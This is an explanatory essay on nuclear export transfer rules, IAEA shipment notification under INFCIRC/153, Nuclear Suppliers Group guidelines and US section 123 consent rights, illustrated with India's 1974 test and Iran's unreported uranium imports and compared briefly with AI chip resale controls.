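# Supplier Consent and Transfer Notification in Nuclear Trade and AI Chip Exports

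## The kinds of transfer rule, from reports to consent

A transfer rule governs what a buyer may do with a sensitive good after the first sale. Governments that export reactors, reactor fuel and other nuclear goods have attached such rules to their sales since the 1950s, because a buyer could pass a civilian shipment on to a country or plant that the seller would never have supplied directly. Some rules only require the buyer to report a transfer, while others forbid it until the seller's government consents. The United States now requires licences for many resales of advanced AI chips, so people who draft chip rules face choices that nuclear exporters have long faced.

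A transfer rule can involve up to four parties. Country A, the supplier, sells reactor fuel to country B, the recipient. Later, B wants to send the fuel to country C, the third party, and in nuclear trade this is called a retransfer. The fourth party, if there is one, is an international body that has inspectors or a register of shipments but no fuel of its own.

### Why it matters where the fuel goes

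Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bomb designers want about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, and enriching uranium to 5 percent takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that this differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) and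 75 kilograms in anything less enriched. If B ships 20 tonnes of fuel at 4.5 percent, about a year's supply for one large reactor, the shipment holds 900 kilograms of uranium-235, or twelve significant quantities. C would need an enrichment plant to enrich the fuel further before it could make a bomb from it.

Reprocessing begins with spent fuel. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste products. A reprocessing plant dissolves or melts the spent fuel and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium so that they can go into new fuel. France, Russia and a few other countries do this today. The United States built some of the world's largest reprocessing plants, mainly to make weapons material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. Plutonium makes up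 roughly 1 percent of ordinary spent fuel, so B's 20 tonnes would yield about 200 kilograms, and the significant quantity for plutonium is only 8 kilograms. That is why suppliers care about spent fuel at least as much as fresh fuel, and why many hard cases in nuclear trade concern a country that wants to send spent fuel somewhere for reprocessing. The National Academies add that host countries can often convert enrichment and reprocessing plants to weapons work easily.

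### One shipment, six rules

Take B's shipment to C and change only the rule.

Under the lightest rule, B ships the fuel and *reports afterwards*. The IAEA's model text for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, usually called INFCIRC/153, contains a version of this rule. It treats an export as a change in inventory, which the state must report within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened. Fuel that leaves on 1 March could therefore go unreported until 30 April. If this were the only rule, the agency might not learn of the shipment until after C had unloaded it.

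*Advance notice* is given before the material leaves. Under the same model text, B must notify the IAEA of larger shipments once it has a contract with C, and normally at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping. The agency can then send inspectors to identify, measure and seal the fuel, but nothing it does or plans in response may delay the transfer "in any way". The notice is still useful because it lets the agency check what left B against what arrived in C.

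With *notice and a waiting period*, B must tell the receiver and then hold the fuel for a set time, after which the transfer can go ahead if nobody has objected. US law has a similar rule, but the executive branch gives the notice and Congress may object. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) describes a 2010 arrangement on how India would reprocess fuel covered by its agreement with the United States. It was to take effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it within 30 days of session. Congress passed none, so the arrangement could take effect. Anyone drafting such a rule has to specify what an objection does. If an objection only starts a discussion, the rule is advance notice with a longer lead time.

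Under *case-by-case consent*, B may not ship until the holder of the right approves that particular shipment. In August 1978 the US Department of Energy told two congressional committees that Japan had asked to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. This matches the example shipment, with the United States as A, Japan as B and the United Kingdom as C, except that the fuel was spent rather than fresh. The United States approved the request, and similar approvals followed for the next ten years.

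The two governments' revised agreement of 1988 gave Japan *advance consent*, valid for 30 years, to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. Under advance consent, the supplier approves a whole class of shipments once, and the recipient does not need separate approval for each shipment in that class.

The last kind of rule is the *ban*. UN Security Council resolutions prohibit anyone from supplying North Korea with any item on the nuclear suppliers' control lists, so B cannot ask for approval. A ban can also be conditional. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters that began meeting in 1971, bases its rules on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five of its member states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the committee's condition on retransfers: listed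 items may not go on to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards on them, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection. Under this rule, B does not need a supplier's approval, but C must have accepted safeguards before B can ship.

B and C can always call off their own deal, so the last column of the table leaves them out.

| Rule | Who must act | If the receiver of the notice or request stays silent | Who else can stop the shipment |
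|---|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards | B, after shipping | Nothing changes; the fuel has already gone | Nobody |
| Advance notice | B, before shipping | The fuel goes on the date B chose | Nobody |
| Notice with a waiting period | B gives notice and waits; the receiver must object in time | The fuel goes when the period ends | The receiver, if its objection binds B |
| Case-by-case consent | B asks; the holder of the right must approve | The fuel stays in B | The holder, by refusing or by never answering |
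| Advance consent | The holder, once; B then keeps each shipment within the terms | The fuel goes | The holder, but only by suspending or withdrawing consent where the agreement allows it |
| Ban | B, by not shipping | The fuel stays in B | The ban already forbids it; only someone with power to waive or amend the ban can release it |

The column on silence probably deserves more attention from drafters than it usually gets. A rule that gives an office 30 days to object looks much like one that gives it 30 days to approve, but the two can produce opposite results when the office misses its deadline. An understaffed office lets shipments through by accident under a waiting period, but under case-by-case consent it blocks them by accident, and B's reactor operators bear the delay.

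The six rules also can't be neatly ranked by how much control they give the holder of the consent right. Advance consent is a form of prior consent, and the holder gives up nothing until it signs. But after signing, it has less say over any single shipment than it would under a waiting period, because it has no chance to object. Under Japan's 30 years of advance consent, Washington had fewer decisions to make than when it handled requests every year.

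All of these are legal powers, but B has the fuel and the port, so it can physically ship without permission. If it does, A's remedies mostly come later and affect future trade. US law, for instance, requires a halt to nuclear exports to any country that the President finds has materially violated its cooperation agreement, unless the President waives the halt.

### How strong the power is, and who holds it

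In ordinary nuclear trade, no international official approves retransfers, though the phrase "international control" can suggest otherwise. Powers over transfers differ in two independent ways. One is whether the holder may only know about a shipment or may also stop it. The other is whether the holder is a supplier state or an international body.

The IAEA has very wide reach but little power over transfers. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its inspectors may examine a plant's records, measure the nuclear material themselves, and use seals and surveillance equipment. But under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the standard kind for countries without nuclear weapons, the only stated purpose of these powers is to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons, not to choose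 B's customers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that agree by consensus on guidelines for nuclear sales. The guidelines include a "trigger list" of items that a supplier should export only with safeguards and formal promises from the buyer's government. They are not legally binding, and each member carries them out through its own law. The group says in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) that it has no formal secretariat, no general budget and no mechanism for limiting supply, and that it takes no collective decisions on licence applications. The guidelines do provide for consent to some retransfers, but the individual supplier gives that consent, not the group.

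The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. The department also controls nuclear-related dual-use goods, which, as Kerr and Nikitin note, can leave the United States without the formal cooperation agreement that US law requires for reactors and fuel. BIS has a strong power and answers only to the US government. US law extends some of its licensing to re-exports, which are shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another.

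An international agency and a supplier country can both have rights over the same shipment. When a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement sends US-supplied fuel abroad, it must notify the IAEA and get US consent. The notice helps the IAEA account for the fuel, while the consent requirement lets the United States block the transfer. The UN Security Council has used a stronger international power by banning nuclear supplies to North Korea, but that ban targets one country in a crisis. The UN does not decide on individual fuel shipments between countries.

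### India's 1974 test

Suppliers' conditions were loose at first. In 1956 the United States agreed to provide heavy water for CIRUS, a research reactor Canada was supplying to India. Some reactors need heavy water to run on natural uranium. India promised to use it to research and use atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". CIRUS started up in 1960, and India began extracting plutonium from its spent fuel in 1964, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. On 18 May 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS in what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

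Whether India had broken its word depended on what "peaceful" meant. A US diplomatic cable sent that same day, Schneider (1974), *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, says that the United States had told India in 1970, fourteen years after making the deal, that it would not count any nuclear explosive as a peaceful use of CIRUS plutonium. India had never accepted that reading, and the deal itself did not settle the point. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister a month after the test that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

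The plutonium never left India, so even a perfect retransfer rule would not have caught anything. The weak points in the arrangement were a vague promise about use and lax safeguards. When Canada later cut off reactor fuel and equipment as a penalty, the Soviet Union filled the gap, as the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) recounts. A supplier that tightens its terms alone may lose the customer to a competitor.

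For that reason, seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. France was reluctant to join. It had refused to sign the NPT, and its diplomats feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel of nuclear "haves". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger won the French over by promising that the group would decide by consensus. As a result, the group moved at the pace of its most reluctant member and had no authority over any of its members, which is still how the Nuclear Suppliers Group works. It had grown to 15 countries by the time it released its guidelines in early 1978.

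In March 1978 the United States also tightened its own law. To get a cooperation agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the law provided for a halt to exports if a country tested a nuclear device. Such agreements must now also require US consent before the partner retransfers or reprocesses the material. The first request to go through the new procedure came five months later, when Japan asked to ship spent fuel to Britain.

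### The same question for AI chips

A handful of companies, most of them American, design the most capable AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. A small group of governments could therefore attach conditions to a large share of world supply, much as the nuclear exporters did in the 1970s. The chips are also worth diverting, because one can sell for tens of thousands of dollars and buyers who cannot get them legally will pay more.

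Resale looks harder to control for chips than for reactor fuel. Fuel moves in heavy, conspicuous consignments between a small number of licensed operators, and C needs a suitable reactor or a specialised plant to use it. A chip fits in hand luggage and will run in almost any well-equipped data centre. With chips, B is also often a private company, and its government may not know that the company has resold them.

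## Notifying the IAEA of nuclear transfers

Nuclear trade already has a working system that requires notice of transfers but not consent. The rules are in seven short paragraphs (91 to 97) of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), and they require both the exporting and importing countries to give notice. Countries' own agreements follow this model closely, sometimes with the same paragraph numbers.

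The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT are outside this model, but they have separately promised to notify the IAEA before they send nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons. China made its promise in a letter that the IAEA published, and it uses the same threshold as the model. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Circumstances requiring advance notification* says the exporting company must notify the commission in writing of any proposed shipment over the threshold.

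### What counts as a sizeable shipment

The threshold is one *effective kilogram*, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For plutonium it is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight in kilograms (W) multiplied by the square of the enrichment (e), with the enrichment written as a fraction:

effective kilograms = W × e²

W × e is the amount of uranium-235 in the shipment. Multiplying by e again lowers the result for less enriched uranium, so a kilogram of uranium-235 counts twenty times as much in 90 percent enriched uranium as in 4.5 percent reactor fuel. Below 1 percent, the model replaces e² with fixed multipliers of 0.0001 for natural uranium and 0.00005 for thorium and for uranium depleted to 0.5 percent or less.

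The table compares the threshold with the significant quantities in the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

| Material | Weight that equals one effective kilogram | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 12.5% |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.2 kg | 4% |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 20% |
| Uranium at 4.5% | 494 kg | 30% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) | 20 tonnes | 100% |

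For every material in the table, a country would have to give notice of any single shipment containing more than one significant quantity, roughly a bomb's worth. For weapons-grade uranium, the threshold is far lower than that. The formula leaves a small gap for uranium enriched to between 0.75 and about 1.3 percent, where a shipment just under the threshold can contain up to a third more than a significant quantity. The gap probably matters little, because such uranium still needs nearly as much enrichment as natural uranium does.

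An exporter could also try to avoid advance notice by splitting a large shipment into small ones. The model therefore adds up successive shipments to the same country within three months and requires notice if the total exceeds one effective kilogram. But a country that sent 900 grams of plutonium to the same customer every 100 days would never have to give advance notice, and the ninth shipment, a little over two years after the first, would bring the total past the 8 kilograms of a significant quantity. Shipments to different countries are not added together. Each small shipment must still appear in the exporter's monthly reports, so the agency would learn of it, but only later.

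Uranium concentrate from a mine falls under a looser rule, because full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. An exporter that sends concentrate to a non-nuclear-weapon state for nuclear use must tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination. The model agreement sets no minimum quantity or deadline for this notification.

### The shipment from B to C, with dates

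Take the shipment from the previous section, 20 tonnes of fuel at 4.5 percent. Its effective kilograms are 20,000 × 0.045 × 0.045 = 40.5, about forty times the threshold, so B must give notice. (After the fuel has been through a reactor, the 200 kilograms of plutonium in it would count for 200 effective kilograms, which makes the spent fuel nearly five times as weighty as the fresh fuel was.)

Suppose B and C sign their contract on 10 December, B's operator starts packing on 20 February, and the ship sails on 1 March. Notice is normally due two weeks before packing starts, rather than before the ship sails, so the deadline is 6 February. B and the agency may agree on a different procedure.

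B's notice must identify the material and, if possible, give its expected quantity and composition. It must also name the part of B's nuclear accounts that the fuel will leave, the destination country, the place and dates of packing, and the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival. Finally, it must give the point at which C will take over responsibility for the fuel and the likely date of that handover.

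The agency can now send inspectors to the place B has named, but it must warn B at least 24 hours before they arrive. The inspectors attach any seals after the operator has packed the fuel. B can also request seals, and a careful exporter might, because a seal that arrives unbroken is good evidence that B sent what it declared.

Responsibility for the fuel passes from B to C at the point they have agreed, and at the latest when the fuel reaches its destination. Neither a country whose waters or airspace the fuel merely crosses nor the country whose flag the ship flies ever becomes responsible for it. If B and C choose the moment the fuel comes ashore, and that happens on 2 April, B is responsible for it throughout the voyage. If the fuel goes missing at sea, or a significant delay makes B suspect a loss, B must send the IAEA a special report at once.

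C must notify the IAEA as far ahead as it can, and no later than 2 April. The notice includes the date C plans to unpack the fuel, so that inspectors can be there. B's ordinary accounting report is due afterwards, by 30 April, and C's is due by 30 May, ninety days after the ship sailed. If the fuel would not be under IAEA safeguards in C, B would instead have to arrange for C to confirm the transfer to the agency within three months of C accepting responsibility for the fuel.

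### Paragraph 93 and delay

Under paragraph 93, the agency may exercise any of its rights before shipment only if it does not delay the transfer. This rules out delay from any action the agency has taken or "contemplated" in response to the notice.

The word "contemplated" matters to drafters because it prevents the agency from asking B to wait a few days for inspectors who are already on their way. If they arrive late, the fuel leaves unmeasured. Paragraph 96 applies the same rule to unpacking at the destination.

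The condition restrains only the agency. B's own export authority can still hold the fuel for as long as its law allows, and A can block the shipment if it kept a right of consent when it sold the fuel. The condition also covers only what the agency does because of the notice. Under paragraph 18, the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member governments, may call on a country to take a step that is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material. A lawyer could argue that holding a suspicious shipment until inspectors have measured it is such a step. The wording doesn't settle this, but even if the argument is right, the Board could only call on B to hold the fuel. Its reason would have to be that inspectors need to check the material, since distrust of C would not be sufficient.

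### Comparing the two accounts

Most of the value of the notices and reports comes from comparing one country's with another's. For each shipment that an exporter reports, the agency looks for the importer's matching receipt, a process it calls *transit matching*. Twice a year it sends member states the results and asks them about anything it could not match. B and C could hide a diversion on the way only by filing matching false reports. Otherwise, one of them would have to explain the discrepancy.

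Matching reports of nuclear transfers takes a lot of clerical work. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimates that the IAEA receives reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, including some 500,000 transfers within or between countries. The agency's software can pair about 95 percent of the domestic transfers automatically, but only about 25 percent of the foreign ones. People have to work through the rest. An unmatched shipment is therefore usually the result of inconsistent paperwork, and the agency must pick out any real diversion from many innocent mismatches. Anyone planning a register for another kind of good should expect the same problem, and should fix the format of serial numbers and dates before the first report comes in.

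Whether a match comes soon enough depends on the material. The IAEA's glossary estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, if it already had all the plants and had tested the process. The estimate is three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, so B's and C's reports, which would both be in after ninety days, would come just about in time. The estimate is one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel and one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide, so the oxide could be made into bomb parts before the first monthly report was due. Advance notice matters most for plutonium shipments, because it lets inspectors see and seal the material before it leaves and be present when C unpacks it.

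### Iran's unreported uranium

Iran's case shows what happens when a shipment stays under the threshold and the importer keeps quiet. In 1991 Iran imported 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, along with 400 kilograms each of two other uranium compounds. It reported none of this. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the agency put the total at 0.13 effective kilograms. (The compounds weighed 1.8 tonnes, but only the uranium in them counts, about 1.3 tonnes.)

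When the agency confronted it in 2003, Iran argued that it had not needed to file a report because the shipment came to less than one effective kilogram. The agency answered that this threshold applies only to advance notice, and that every import of uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment, however small, must go into the ordinary accounting reports. The agency's reading is the better one, since the model agreement puts the two duties in separate paragraphs and attaches the threshold to only one of them. The mistake, if it was one, is easy to make, and a drafter can prevent it with one sentence saying that a shipment too small for advance notice must still be reported.

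Iran filed its report on the import in April 2003, about twelve years late. By then it had turned most of one compound into uranium metal, irradiated small amounts of another in a research reactor, and disposed of some of the waste at a site near Qom where inspectors could no longer verify it.

Matching eventually worked. The supplier confirmed the transfers after repeated questions from the agency, and Iran then admitted receiving the uranium. Arms Control Today reported that a US State Department official named China as the supplier. China's promise of advance notice would not have helped, because it too starts at one effective kilogram.

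The agency noted that 0.13 effective kilograms is "not insignificant" for a country's ability to do nuclear research and development. The effective kilogram measures how much closer a shipment would bring a country to having the material for a bomb, but it is a poor measure of how much the country could learn from the shipment.

### Equipment and the Additional Protocol

The notification paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 cover nuclear material, so a country could import an entire set of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without having to notify the agency under them. In its 2003 report on Iran, the agency pointed out that a workshop making centrifuge parts and a plant making heavy water were not nuclear facilities that Iran had to declare under its safeguards agreement.

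The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, partly fills this gap for countries that accept it. Its long annex lists equipment and non-nuclear materials, including heavy water and reactor-grade graphite. For each export of a listed item, the exporting country reports what it sent and how much, when the shipment left, and where in the receiving country the buyer means to use it. The reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

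The importer has to confirm the information only if the agency asks, and then has another 60 days. If an exporter ships listed equipment on 2 January, its report is due by 30 May. If the agency asks the importer about the shipment on 30 May, the answer is due by 29 July, almost seven months after the equipment left. These reports come after the transfer and are slower than the monthly reports on nuclear material, but they can still be useful because equipment takes time to install and run. The protocol also gives inspectors access to a location that the importer names in its confirmation. If the importer can't provide that access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency some other way.

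The first printing of the protocol misstated the importer's duty. Read literally, it required a country to confirm, as importer, what it had itself reported as exporter. A sheet of corrections, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), changed the wording so that the importer confirms what "another State" has reported. The cross-check between two countries depends on that wording.

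### Who hears about the notice

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep the information it receives confidential. The agency may give specific details to the Board of Governors and to staff who need them for their work, but only as far as the agency's job requires. Because it may not pass the information to other governments, the common argument that notice gives governments time to act is only partly true of INFCIRC/153.

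When B tells the IAEA on 6 February that it will send the fuel to C, the agency is not free to tell A, the original supplier. A will know about the transfer if B had to ask for its consent, or if A's own intelligence services or records of exported material are good enough to reveal it. Otherwise A, which might want to stop the shipment, will not hear of it, and the IAEA has no power to stop it. Governments, however, may volunteer what they know to the agency, including which export requests they have turned down.

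The notices are secret because they reveal who buys from whom, how much and when, and countries would be more reluctant to send them if their competitors could read them. But a drafter who wants notice to give governments time to respond has to include a provision for that, for example by requiring B to send a copy to A.

### Should the agency be able to refuse?

INFCIRC/153 adopted a notice requirement instead of the stronger rule in the IAEA's older system, INFCIRC/66, under which the agency had to satisfy itself about safeguards at the destination before certain transfers. Paragraph 4 suggests why: safeguards are to avoid hampering countries' economic development and their cooperation in peaceful nuclear work, "including international exchange of nuclear material". Countries without nuclear weapons were opening all their civilian nuclear plants to inspection, and it would have been a lot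 to ask them to also accept a veto over their fuel supply.

Another good argument for leaving refusals to governments is that they are better placed to judge a buyer's intentions. To refuse a shipment to C, someone has to decide that C is likely to misuse it. Inspectors are good at establishing how much uranium is in a container, but they have no special ability to judge what a government intends, and the agency deliberately leaves intentions out when it analyses the routes by which a country could get bomb material. Governments make such judgements all the time. They have intelligence services and diplomatic leverage, and they answer to their own voters when a refusal costs an exporter money. If the agency began to refuse shipments, each time it would be accusing a country whose cooperation its inspectors need. Countries would also lobby over every contested case, because the agency's Board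 is made up of governments.

The objection is that notice lets the agency record a diversion but not stop it. The agency gets two weeks' warning, seals the containers, watches them leave, and can later document exactly what C did with them. If C then blocks the inspectors, the Board can report C to the UN Security Council, but C will already have the material.

This objection is strong, but Iran's imports are the wrong example for it. Nobody asked the agency about that shipment, so it could not have used a right to refuse. The duty to report helped because breaking it was an offence in itself. The agency only had to show that 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds had arrived unreported, not that Iran wanted a bomb. The stated aim of safeguards includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection", and a reporting duty raises that risk even when nobody can block a shipment. Detection was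 not early in this case, since it took twelve years, and the strength of the deterrent depends on how well the agency matches reports.

The objection is much stronger against a shipment that everyone reports properly. Suppose B tells the IAEA, on time and in full, that it will send 50 kilograms of separated plutonium to C, which has accepted safeguards but which most of its neighbours think wants a weapon. The inspectors find what they expect, yet C now has enough plutonium for six bombs and could convert it within weeks of expelling them. Better notice would not solve this, because nobody lacks information. If B's government is willing to send the plutonium, the only other government with a legal right to stop the transfer is a supplier that kept a right of consent in the original sale.

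## Obtaining a right to approve retransfers

A supplier gets a right to approve retransfers by making the buyer agree to it before the goods leave, because the supplier has much less to bargain with once the fuel or reactor has arrived. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines describe the conditions its members should ask for. Each member writes those conditions into its own export rules, and an agreement between the supplier's and buyer's governments then binds the buyer to them.

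### Paragraph 9 of the suppliers' guidelines

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), usually called Part 1, cover retransfers in paragraph 9. Its general condition applies to everything on the trigger list, from uranium to reactor parts, and to the related technology. Before supplier A sells to buyer B, B must assure A that anyone who later receives the goods from B will have given the same assurances A required of B. If B promised peaceful use and IAEA safeguards, a later recipient, C, must promise them too, but this condition doesn't give A any say in who C is.

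One of B's promises was to pass the conditions on, so C's assurance must include the same promise, and so must the assurance of any country that C later sells to. In theory, every buyer is bound by the conditions.

For the most dangerous goods, paragraph 9 also requires A's consent. B needs it to retransfer plants, equipment or technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. B also needs it for heavy water itself and for any material "usable for nuclear weapons".

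B also needs A's consent to retransfer any item on the trigger list, however harmless, if B does not require full-scope safeguards when it exports. Full-scope safeguards are IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme, and members of the group have required them for new supply agreements since April 1992. If B requires them of its own customers, A can leave the choice of customer to B, because B will apply much the same test as A would.

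B's 20 tonnes of fuel, enriched to 4.5 percent, probably do not count as usable for weapons, because nobody could make a bomb from the fuel without enriching it further. If B insists on full-scope safeguards, it can send the fuel to C without asking A, once C has given the assurances. B would need A's consent to send C separated plutonium. Spent fuel is harder to classify, because the 200 kilograms of plutonium in it could go into a bomb only after someone has reprocessed the fuel, and paragraph 9 does not define "usable". A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by naming the materials and enrichment levels that need consent.

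The guidelines are weaker on what B does with the material at home. Under paragraph 8, suppliers of weapons-usable material, or of plants that produce it, should seek provisions for mutual agreement on reprocessing, storage and use, but only "whenever appropriate and practicable". A supplier that wants a firm veto over reprocessing has to obtain it through its own law and negotiations.

### Derived items

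A country that buys a nuclear plant is more likely to sell what the plant makes, or a copy of the plant, than to resell the plant itself. Paragraph 9 therefore also covers trigger list items derived from a supplied plant, or produced with the help of supplied equipment or technology.

Suppose A sells B a reactor and B fuels it with uranium from somewhere else. The plutonium that forms in the fuel is derived from A's reactor, even though A never owned the uranium. Or suppose A sells B an enrichment plant, and B's engineers use what they learn there to build centrifuges of the same type. B needs A's consent to sell those centrifuges to C, just as it would to resell the ones A supplied.

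Derived material is fairly easy to trace because plant operators already keep accounts of every batch, but know-how is much harder. After ten years of running A's plant, B's engineers will know many things that they could also have learned elsewhere, and B can always say that its new centrifuge is its own design. Paragraph 9 sets no threshold for how much a machine must draw on A's technology, and no date after which the connection lapses. The group's original 1978 guidelines dealt with a similar problem in safeguards by requiring a buyer of sensitive technology to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period. Nobody had to prove where the design came from. A consent rule could use the same presumption.

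The supplier can also withhold the know-how. Under paragraph 7, suppliers of established enrichment technologies should avoid transferring design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable, and should seek terms under which the buyer cannot copy the plant. The buyer of such a plant, known in the trade as a "black box", gets enriched uranium from it but does not learn how to build another.

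### Promises between governments

If a sale will give A a consent right, paragraph 9 calls for government-to-government assurances. A promise from the purchasing company is much weaker, since companies go bankrupt and change owners. B's government also controls the customs posts and can still be held to its promise decades later.

Even a sincere government may be unable to keep its promise. Under paragraph 9, suppliers should therefore consider holding back when B's export and transshipment controls are too weak to prevent forbidden retransfers. The standard for these controls comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all states to have them.

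Most of the guidelines concern sales to countries without nuclear weapons, but the retransfer rule applies to sales to "any State". The guidelines give no reason for this, but the probable reason is the risk of resale. France and China don't need A's reprocessing equipment to make a bomb, but if A sold it to them with no conditions on resale, they could resell it to a country that A would have refused.

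Part 2 of the guidelines covers dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The buyer must declare what it will use the goods for and where. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain an assurance that the buyer will get the supplier's consent before retransferring the goods, or any replica of them, to a third country. This rule is less strict than the one for trigger list items, probably because dual-use trade is much larger and mostly unrelated to nuclear work.

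Nearly every provision in both parts uses "should" because the guidelines bind members politically, not legally. Under paragraph 11, each member should give them legal force through its own licensing rules and penalties. B's legal duty is to A, under the agreement they signed.

### The nine conditions of section 123

The United States gets its consent rights through section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Much of the section's present content comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, the law that Congress passed four years after India's test. Before American companies can export reactors, major reactor parts or fuel, the buyer's government must sign a cooperation agreement with Washington. The agreement permits trade but doesn't promise any. Kerr and Nikitin list nine conditions that it must meet if the partner is a country without nuclear weapons:

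1. Safeguards stay on everything supplied, permanently.
2. The partner accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.
3. The partner uses nothing supplied for explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its goods back in certain cases.
5. The partner retransfers nothing without US consent.
6. The partner keeps the material physically secure.
7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess the material without US approval.
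8. The partner gets US approval in advance for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. All these conditions also apply to anything the partner makes or builds with sensitive US nuclear technology.

The retransfer condition covers supplied material and plants, certain secret nuclear data, and any plutonium or enriched uranium that the partner produces with them, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade law. The partner must guarantee that none of this will go "to unauthorized persons or beyond the jurisdiction or control of the cooperating party" without US consent. Because the condition also bars transfers to unauthorised persons, a partner could break it without anything crossing a border.

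If the United States supplied B's 20 tonnes of fuel, B needs US consent to send it to C, whatever safeguards B demands from its own customers. US law sets no minimum quantity for this condition, which applies even to minor sales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license some components without a cooperation agreement, but only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them, does not use them for any explosive purpose and promises not to retransfer them without US consent.

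Nuclear traders call material *obligated* if it is subject to a supplier's conditions, and one batch can be obligated to several governments. If a country uses Australian uranium in a US-supplied reactor, the plutonium in the spent fuel is subject to both Australian and US conditions. The country then needs both governments' consent to send the fuel abroad for reprocessing.

The condition on enrichment and reprocessing covers what happens inside B, where a retransfer rule does not apply. A supplier veto over reprocessing would at least have made India's extraction of plutonium from the CIRUS fuel a clear breach. US agreements must require consent before the partner alters the "form or content" of American material, or of any material processed in a plant that contains supplied American technology.

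This condition doesn't cover B's own uranium in a plant that B built with its own technology. A partner can therefore keep all nine promises and still build an enrichment industry alongside its American reactors, so some members of Congress want partners to renounce enrichment and reprocessing altogether, which the law doesn't require.

The right of return applies if the partner explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. The United States may then demand the material and equipment it supplied, and any plutonium or enriched uranium the partner produced with them. A forbidden retransfer does not trigger the right, although the President can respond to one by halting further exports. A return would also be very hard to carry out, because a working reactor cannot be shipped back and a government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to help remove spent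 fuel. The right is probably more useful as a legal claim, because a partner that keeps the material after a demand can no longer claim to hold it lawfully. The suppliers' guidelines contain a narrower version. If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer refuses substitute checks, the buyer should let the supplier take its goods back.

Drafters also need to consider how long a consent right lasts. Most US agreements run for 30 years, while a reactor can operate for 60 and plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Argentina's agreement expires in October 2027 unless both governments extend it. The law makes safeguards permanent, but a consent right outlives the agreement only if the text provides for that. American negotiators usually include such a provision.

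### Licences for each shipment

After the agreement takes effect, each export still needs a licence or other authorisation. The licensing criteria repeat most of the nine conditions, including the bans on retransfer and reprocessing without prior US approval. They leave out the right of return and the approval of plutonium storage, and they ban explosive uses but not other military uses.

The repetition is useful because licence applications continue for decades after the agreement is signed, and each one lets the commission ask whether the promises still hold.

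Licensing also gave Congress a way to affect sales under agreements older than the 1978 Act, which Washington could not rewrite alone. The 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, gave the United States no veto over reprocessing. From 1980, presidents issued a waiver every year so that exports to Europe could continue, until a new agreement took effect in April 1996. A supplier that does not ask for a consent right at the start may wait decades to get one.

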